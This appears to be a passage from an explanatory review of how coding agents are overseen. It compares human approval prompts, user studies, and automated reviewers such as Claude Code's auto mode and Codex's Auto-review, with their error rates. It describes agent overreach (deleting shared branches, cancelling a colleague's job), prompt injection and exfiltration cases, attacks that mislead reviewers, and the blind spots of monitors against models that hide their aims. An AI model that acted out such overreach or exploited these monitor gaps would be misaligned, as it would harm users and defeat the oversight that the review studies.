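In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the cumulative violations, which suggests that a gate can detect few of them if it considers each call alone. Removing only the links between files and their sources reduced the number caught to 48. Without the user's own restriction, the monitor caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. Each check took about 24 milliseconds and needed no language model.

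The monitor works less well when part of the record is missing. In that test, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. This matters for an office that uses other companies' servers, because it may not see what those servers do with a file. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing unknowns to a person with an explanation of what is missing. The attacks were also variations on only 24 templates, and when the researchers used attacks adapted to the monitor, it caught 60 of the 80.

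### Destination checks and hard denials

Sometimes acceptable content becomes a leak because of where it is sent. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command can expose the code if the repository is public. As of August 2026, the reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode checks whether the destination of a push or a proposed code change is public, private or trusted before the action runs. It also has separate rules for where secrets and other confidential information may go. Such a check works whether the agent was attacked or chose a bad fallback, as it did in the case of the report.

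The check has to identify the destination precisely. In the Claude Cowork case, the domain was legitimate but the account belonged to the attacker. A destination can also change after the check, for example if someone makes a private repository public.

Anthropic classes exfiltration as a "hard deny", a category of actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve. Users who want to send code or secrets outside have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own hard denies, which apply even when an employee asks for the action. ConLeash's prohibitions also override later approvals.

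A hard denial protects against a tired or deceived user because the user can't lift it just by agreeing in the conversation. It still depends on the reviewer recognizing the action as exfiltration, which doesn't always happen. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, but narrower rules still apply before the reviewer sees a call, so a standing permission for one command could let exfiltration through without review.

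If the purchasing office set a hard denial on the agent sending price lists outside the company, a clerk who had to give one to an auditor would send it personally. That takes a minute, and nothing the agent has read can change the recipient. The clerk should still attach the original file, because a file the agent prepared might contain more than the price list.

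## What people catch when asked to approve

Hosts often ask the user to decide on a tool call when the host's rules don't settle it, and Hossain and colleagues suggest doing the same when a monitor's record has gaps. This only helps if users refuse the calls they should refuse.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how often people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

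Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a false-negative rate of 86.4%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but in this setting it might only bring the refusal rate back to about 17%.

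The setting probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume that nothing in an environment built for a study mattered. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did much better. The post calls the participants professional testers, while a chart from it that Willison reproduces calls them developers, and it isn't clear how many could read a shell command well. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-positive rate for either side, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

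Even so, if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

### Combining a person and a reviewer

Using both might seem best. Anthropic published the two totals and the two counts of disagreement, and the other numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
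| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a host ran a call only when both the reviewer and the person allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the reviewer alone (89.0%). To catch those six, the person would have had to answer a prompt for every call the reviewer allowed.

If people and the reviewer made their mistakes independently, people would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, but they refused only six. Some commands may look more innocent than others to both people and models. Six is a small number, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

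A host could also ask the person to confirm each block and treat the answer as final. If the testers had made the same decisions, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked, fewer than the testers stopped on their own. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt and would presumably look harder at a rare one with a warning. But it does show how many of a good reviewer's correct blocks can be undone if a person can overrule it with one click. After a block, auto mode usually has the agent look for another approach, and it falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

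### Habit and unreadable prompts

The idea that people stop reading prompts is much older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues trace it through research on consent dialogs and security warnings. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screen when installing an app. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

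That last finding is a reason not to treat inattention as a fixed trait. Part of the problem is what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever its author wrote. Even a user who read the prompt carefully would have needed to open the script to see what it would do.

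Collected reports contain only cases that went wrong, so these counts can't show how often prompts work. They do suggest that fatigue and poor information make each other worse, since people have little reason to read the next prompt if the last one didn't help them decide.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that. Let d be the share of prompts that are for dangerous calls, f the share of harmless calls that the user refuses, and m the share of dangerous calls that the user approves. The approval rate is then

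a = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d × m.

When nearly all calls are harmless, even a careful person approves nearly all of them, so an approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone catches dangerous calls. Suppose one prompt in 100 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous call and 2% of the harmless ones approves 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0% of prompts. A user who approves 86.4% of the dangerous calls, like Anthropic's testers, and refuses 3% of the harmless ones approves 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.864 = 96.9%. The first user is an excellent check and the second is nearly useless, but telling them apart requires a planted dangerous command, as in the controlled study.

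Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. The two rates measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so there is no reason to expect users to refuse 39% of commands. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage with a request when it describes the work in terms they care about. A plan also comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task.

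Anthropic's other field evidence comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Unlike the controlled study, these sessions involved real work with real consequences. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they aren't rates for all sessions.

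### Overreach in a simulated day

Software developers are an unusual group, and shell commands are unusually hard to judge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry and described each action to them in plain language. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach with no attacker involved, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

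One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed each action first and passed some to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Condition | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
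|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups, so none of them got its result by refusing everything.

Standing rules did worst mainly because people usually chose to postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When "ask" rules prompted them, participants approved 133 of 199 overreach actions. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 of the 245 overreach actions went through. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered.

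Caution about blocking something useful explains some of these choices, since three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach. But every action that accessed private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked no necessary actions. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known which actions would follow, a difficulty with any rule made in advance.

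People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. It's not clear why. Some of those most opposed to sharing private information had chosen "never", so they never saw the prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't explain the whole difference, because this group also blocked less overreach even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps a prompt seems safer to someone who has already set rules, but the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

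When people could overrule a model reviewer in Yan's study, they approved nearly half of the overreach it referred to them. The model could allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions along with three necessary ones, so the 53.9% catch rate reflects only the participants' decisions. The prompts used the same neutral wording as in the other groups and didn't show the model's doubts, so a clear warning might have worked better. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't by itself make people stricter.

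Approval in this study isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would be glad of it, and those who approved it authorized it. The study measures whether people hold an agent to its original task, not whether they stop harm.

Nearly two thirds of the participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action refused a $12 travel insurance policy, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Yan's participants had an easier job because they could understand what each action would do, had no coding to get on with, and had reason to stay alert, since more than a third of the requests deserved refusal. Volunteers in the Consent Ledger study also had reason to stay alert, since half of their requests were unsafe.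 A real user who sees a hundred harmless prompts for each bad one is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

The exact numbers warrant some caution. Yan ran one simulated day of about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. After recruiting the first 100 people, Yan added participants only to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random, although the first 100 gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and approving each action remained statistically significant, but the difference between standing rules and model review did not. Yan also sorted the actions into categories by hand. When a model did the sorting in a separate test, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

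### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their own habits. They interviewed 18 users of coding agents between June and August 2026, then used recurring answers to write a survey, which received 115 valid responses. The questions about permissions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

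| Reported habit | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Majorities also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

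People asked to approve tool calls notice whether the agent will read or act. Nearly all of them (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access. Preferring read-only access is a sensible way to avoid deleted files, but it does little against planted instructions or leaks through web requests.

The survey also supports the criticism that part of what looked like inattention in Anthropic's experiment may have been a sensible response to low stakes. Anthropic's testers were working in a controlled or isolated environment, where 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission. But people also relax on real projects. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, planned to read none of the code and only test whether it worked. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

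These answers are self-reported. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented, and respondents probably overstate how carefully they read. The 47.7% who say they read carefully can't be compared directly with the 13.6% of testers who refused, since they are different people in different settings. But a sizable minority admit to approving by default, which they have no obvious reason to exaggerate.

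Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating 20 approvals of the same kind of request as a sign that the user wants it approved automatically in future. The user may only have been tired or in a hurry. The same problem affects systems that learn to predict a user's decisions. A program that always predicted "approve" would be right about 97% of the time on Claude Code's prompts without learning anything about what users want.

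Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had in mind. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file might mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs the password", and an ordinary prompt gives them no way to specify which. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

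### Whether people are indispensable

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agents can't be made secure without human participation. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins available by April 2026, and sorted the ways people take part into five groups.

| Mechanism | Products, of 21 | Papers |
|---|---|---|
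| Limits on files, tools or networks | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's request | 0 | 5 |

The argument that people must stay involved rests on five reasons. Users' requests are too vague to serve as a standard for judging every action. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so no model can infer it, however capable. A model that guards another model can be vulnerable to the same attacks. A user who writes a rule or approves an action expresses their intent directly, which is more reliable than a model's guess. And companies that built their products independently have all ended up relying on people.

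The last reason quickly became dated. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and they found no products that check actions against the user's request. On March 24, shortly before their cutoff, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had announced a preview of a mode in which Claude makes permission decisions for the user. The mode became generally available in July and the default on several plans in August. It still applies the user's rules and can fall back to manual approval, so the model arguably isn't deciding alone, but it does check actions against the user's request. Microsoft's agent kit also now offers trust labels as an experimental feature.

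Even when the counts were current, they were weak evidence that approval prompts protect anyone. They covered what companies had built, and an approval prompt is easy to build and makes the user responsible for the outcome. Testing whether prompts protect people requires measuring what people catch when asked to approve.

Yan's results suggest that writing a rule and approving an action shouldn't be grouped together, as they are in the fourth reason. "Never" rules worked every time they applied, as expected when software enforces a clear instruction. People approving actions in the moment let through between 40% and 67% of the overreach, depending on the group. Direct expression of intent can be reliable, but most people who could write a firm rule chose to be asked later.

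Anthropic's experiment provides little evidence about attacks on the reviewer, because nobody designed its dangerous commands to fool the model. Wunderwuzzi's successful attack on auto mode is better evidence, and it supports Wang and colleagues. But people can be deceived too. An approver who sees only a compromised agent's description of an action is in much the same position as a model that reads planted text.

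Their argument about missing information seems the most likely to hold up. A purchasing clerk may be the only one who knows that a supplier's new address is genuine, or that the manager has agreed to share a price list. None of these studies tests that kind of knowledge. Anthropic chose commands whose danger was plain from the text, so the testers had no advantage over a model. People could do much better relative to a model on calls where they know something it doesn't, and the same experiment would be worth running on such calls.

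But an agent can need information from the user without needing their approval for each call. Wang and colleagues largely agree. They call current forms of participation "broken", describe users as turning into "OK-button machines", and propose finding the unclear points in a request before the agent starts work, so that the user can settle them while still thinking about the task. They hadn't built this or tested it with users. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think it could work, since people already object at that stage.

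For the decisions that remain, Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the product could offer a rule that approves them automatically, while still asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which at least partly answers the worry that repeated clicks don't reflect a preference. In the purchasing office, the clerk could name the suppliers that the assistant may write to and get a prompt only when it proposes writing to someone else. Such prompts would be rare and would ask about something the clerk probably knows.

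Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on. That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to look into them, but the controlled study gives no reason to expect much from a reviewer who sees the same change after answering dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

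## What automated reviewers catch

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of the permission decisions that a user would otherwise make one prompt at a time. Anthropic has described how this reviewer works and published some of its error rates.

### One call through auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a project's code, and a team usually keeps copies on a shared server as well as on each developer's machine. Anthropic describes a case from its incident log in which an agent listed the server's branches, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the local copies.

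Claude Code checks every call in the same order, and the first check that applies determines the outcome. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user's own rules come first. If none applies, calls that only read something or edit a file inside the project folder run without review. There are exceptions for protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, and for the first read outside the project, which prompts the user. Listing the branches changes nothing, so it can run without review, but the command to delete them goes to the reviewer.

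The reviewer starts with a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err toward blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the filter flags a call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.

The reviewer should judge a call by what it would do, however the agent words it. A chain of commands counts as one action, and running a script counts as doing whatever the script does. The reviewer can apply this rule to a script the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is in an earlier call. If the script was already in the project, the reviewer probably sees only its file name.

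The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorized the action, and under its instructions it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" without mentioning the shared server or a mass deletion, so the reviewer should block the command.

The session continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and manual approval returns until the user approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total.

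### When nobody can answer

Companies also run Claude Code from scripts and scheduled jobs, where there is nobody to ask for approval. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached either limit. By September, it instead refused the blocked action and let the agent keep working. A long job can now continue after a series of false alarms, but the change also removes what Anthropic had called a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

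Scripted runs now start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. In that mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook or a developer-supplied function approves it. A company that wants the reviewer to decide has to turn on auto mode for that run. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the call.

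### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, the project's rules file. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, and all tool results, from the reviewer's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

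The reviewer missed more overreach when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the transcript was longer and included the agent's own framing. It missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

A project's rules file, CLAUDE.md, weakens this separation because both the agent and the reviewer read it. A developer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the reviewer ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a project could otherwise include its own exceptions. But a malicious CLAUDE.md could presumably still influence how the reviewer interprets what the user wants.

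The restricted view also prevents the reviewer from checking where a value came from. In another case from the incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The reviewer would receive the job's identifier but not the list it came from, so it couldn't tell whether the job belonged to the user or a colleague, or whether the agent had made up the identifier. The same problem would arise if the purchasing assistant took a reply address from an email, because the reviewer would see the address but not who supplied it.

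Anthropic's reviewer blocks some of these cases. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name came only from earlier command output, and the command refers to the folder through a variable, the reviewer blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder. The reviewer can then check the path against its other rules, though a path alone doesn't show whose folder it is.

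In other cases, the reviewer gets information that doesn't rely on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewer. Developers can also attach notes to a tool result for the reviewer.

If a developer writes "don't push until I review", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload the code, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the condition has been met. But the message may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A refusal rule in the settings avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

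### Work handed to another agent

An agent can give part of a task to a subagent, which works in a separate conversation where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A reviewer that read only that conversation would treat the instruction as authorization, even if the user had never asked for anything like it.

Claude Code's automated reviewer checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the task. It then reviews the subagent's calls under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its full history of actions, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results and passes them on.

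By then, the subagent has already acted, and the main agent still reads its results. The warning helps only if the main agent takes it seriously. In March, Anthropic described a check that runs before the subagent starts, but according to its later documentation, versions before 2.1.178 did not evaluate the task description at that point.

### Error rates by stage

Anthropic published these results in March, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5.

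| Test set | Calls | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach | 52 | Dangerous calls let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | Dangerous calls let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode usable by clearing most of the filter's false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter would flag 850, and the second check would clear about 810 of them. But it would also let through about one in nine of the overreach calls that the filter had caught.

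The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% confidence interval for 9/52 runs from about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 exfiltration cases, the same method gives about 4% to 7%.

The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these same cases, which probably makes its 6.6% look better than it would on new ones. (That figure doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

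In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the change's history on the shared server. The user mentioned the PR but said nothing about overwriting its history. In other cases, the reviewer took one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

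Under Anthropic's current rule, a request overrides an ordinary block only if it directly and specifically describes the action. "Force-push this branch" authorizes overwriting the history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Many requests fall between these two. If a purchasing clerk writes "send the packaging firm what they need", the request clearly covers sending an email, but the reviewer has to guess whether it covers including the price list.

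These error rates also apply to single calls, and an agent may try again after a block. If each attempt independently had probability m of getting through, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. With m = 0.17, that is about 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. In practice, attempts at the same goal aren't independent, since a reviewer that blocks one will probably block a similar one, so the increase should be smaller. Even a smaller increase is a good reason to stop an unattended run after repeated blocks.

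### What blocks reveal

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before collecting 20 false alarms, and three in a row by chance would be extremely rare. But false alarms aren't spread evenly. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks context about the company's systems. By default, it trusts only the project and the servers configured for it, so it may block every attempt to use an ordinary internal service until someone lists that service as trusted.

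A steady number of blocks doesn't show that the reviewer is stopping real harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a small-business software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms alone could produce that number. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Someone would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

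### Tests after March

For its August announcement, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

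Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes, so the results on the unseen set are better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks. It also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real work, because the attacks were designed to find failures and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

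Among flagged sessions, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged.

Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those ten and 150 harmless sessions in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions that involved serious harm would be 10/160, or 6.3%. If they flagged the ten and 410 harmless sessions in auto mode, it would be 10/420, or 2.4%. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result even though auto mode prevents no harm in the example.

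This could happen if a blocked command leads the safety systems to flag a session in which nothing went wrong. The bias could also go the other way, since auto mode sessions tend to be longer and give the agent more chances to do damage. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but a difference in flagging could affect all of them. The share of all sessions that were harmful would be more informative, ideally for similar tasks.

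### Codex's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex agent works freely inside a sandbox, and an automated reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include requests to reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the permitted folders, or make certain MCP calls.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to an automated reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

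| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible, except its hidden reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Relevant ones visible |
| Reply to a blocked agent | Usually a fixed phrase | A written explanation |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
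| At the limit | Returns to manual approval if someone is present | Ends the agent's current turn |

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about what Codex's reviewer reads. The reviewer can find out where a job identifier came from, and it can make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. But planted text and the agent's own account of its work can also reach it. The Trajectory Labs evaluation can't show which choice is safer, because the underlying models differed so much.

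In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but its cases came from real sessions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 99.1% approval rate is a measure of accuracy only if the users' approvals were correct. Since people approve nearly everything, some of the remaining 0.9% may have deserved refusal.

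Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the denial rate fell to 90.2%. They say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it rated them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the rating. Red-teamers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

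Auto-review also has to interpret the user's words. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets the reviewer approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorization. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could act within the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode's reviewer, which judges only actions, can catch a model that conceals its reasoning but not one whose harmful plan consists of ordinary-looking steps.

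### A text classifier applied to actions

Reviewing every call with a large language model takes time and money, so a developer might prefer a small classifier trained to detect prompt injection. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) shows how badly this can work. Fokou built a gate that combines fixed rules, a small classifier and a language model, with a person as the last resort. The classifier was trained on about 16,000 text samples and scored 98.8% on a test of similar text.

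The system blocked all 280 attacks in Fokou's test when it checked every type of action, but it also blocked 18 of 50 harmless actions (36%). The classifier caused 14 of these false alarms. It had been trained to recognize suspicious text, and the harmless actions included writing files and sending emails, which contain a different kind of text. Its confidence score for these mistakes was 1.00, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have removed them.

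By default, the system skips the classifier for seven types of action, including sending email, and refers them to the language model. In this setting, it blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 harmless actions. These results are probably optimistic, because Fokou found gaps during testing, added rules to close them and reported results for the improved version. Even if the tests were representative, zero false alarms in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

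The language model was also inconsistent. It caused the other four false alarms, but it blocked none of those commands in the default run, even though they follow the same path in both settings. Fokou attributes this to variation between runs. The model receives only the action, not the conversation or the user's request. This protects it from text planted elsewhere, but it cannot tell whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic's version that read only tool calls had the same weakness.

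### Opaque and inconsistent

In March, Willison objected to AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, so a company can test it once and know what it will do, whereas a model may allow a call today that it blocked yesterday. Trębacz and colleagues concede the point and say Auto-review gives up determinism for expressivity. They don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

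It can also be hard to find out why a model made a decision. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason given for a denial is now "Blocked by classifier", because the reviewer scores the action on an internal scale and doesn't write an explanation. A developer can guess what was wrong from the blocked call, but can't check the guess directly. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who praised the reviewer for explaining its decision, but most users no longer get an explanation.

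The rules are easier to inspect than the individual decisions. Users can print auto mode's full list of rules, edit them in plain language and ask a model to point out ambiguous ones. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy. But a company can't predict from a rule such as "never send repository contents to third-party code-review APIs" how the model will apply it to a borderline case.

Defenders of model review compare it with what people would otherwise do. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi accepts that auto mode isn't entirely safe but considers it much safer than skipping permissions, and notes that many people were approving requests without thinking. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers supports that comparison for obvious dangers. People are also inconsistent, and they rarely record why they clicked "allow".

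That reply is convincing for calls that no fixed rule could sort, such as those that depend on whether "clean up old branches" includes branches on the server. It doesn't justify using a model where a rule would do. A company that never wants an agent to delete a production database can refuse the command outright, and Claude Code applies such refusals before the reviewer runs. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, blocks the most dangerous commands this way, including those that delete whole folders.

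Companies have to put the rule in the right place, though. Some of auto mode's block rules are "soft", and an individual developer's exception can override one set by the organization. Companies can close the gap left by narrow allow rules by turning on a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode and sends those commands to the reviewer, but this adds some delay.

### Where auto mode is now the default

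When Anthropic released a preview of auto mode in March, it recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. It promised to email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing their default.

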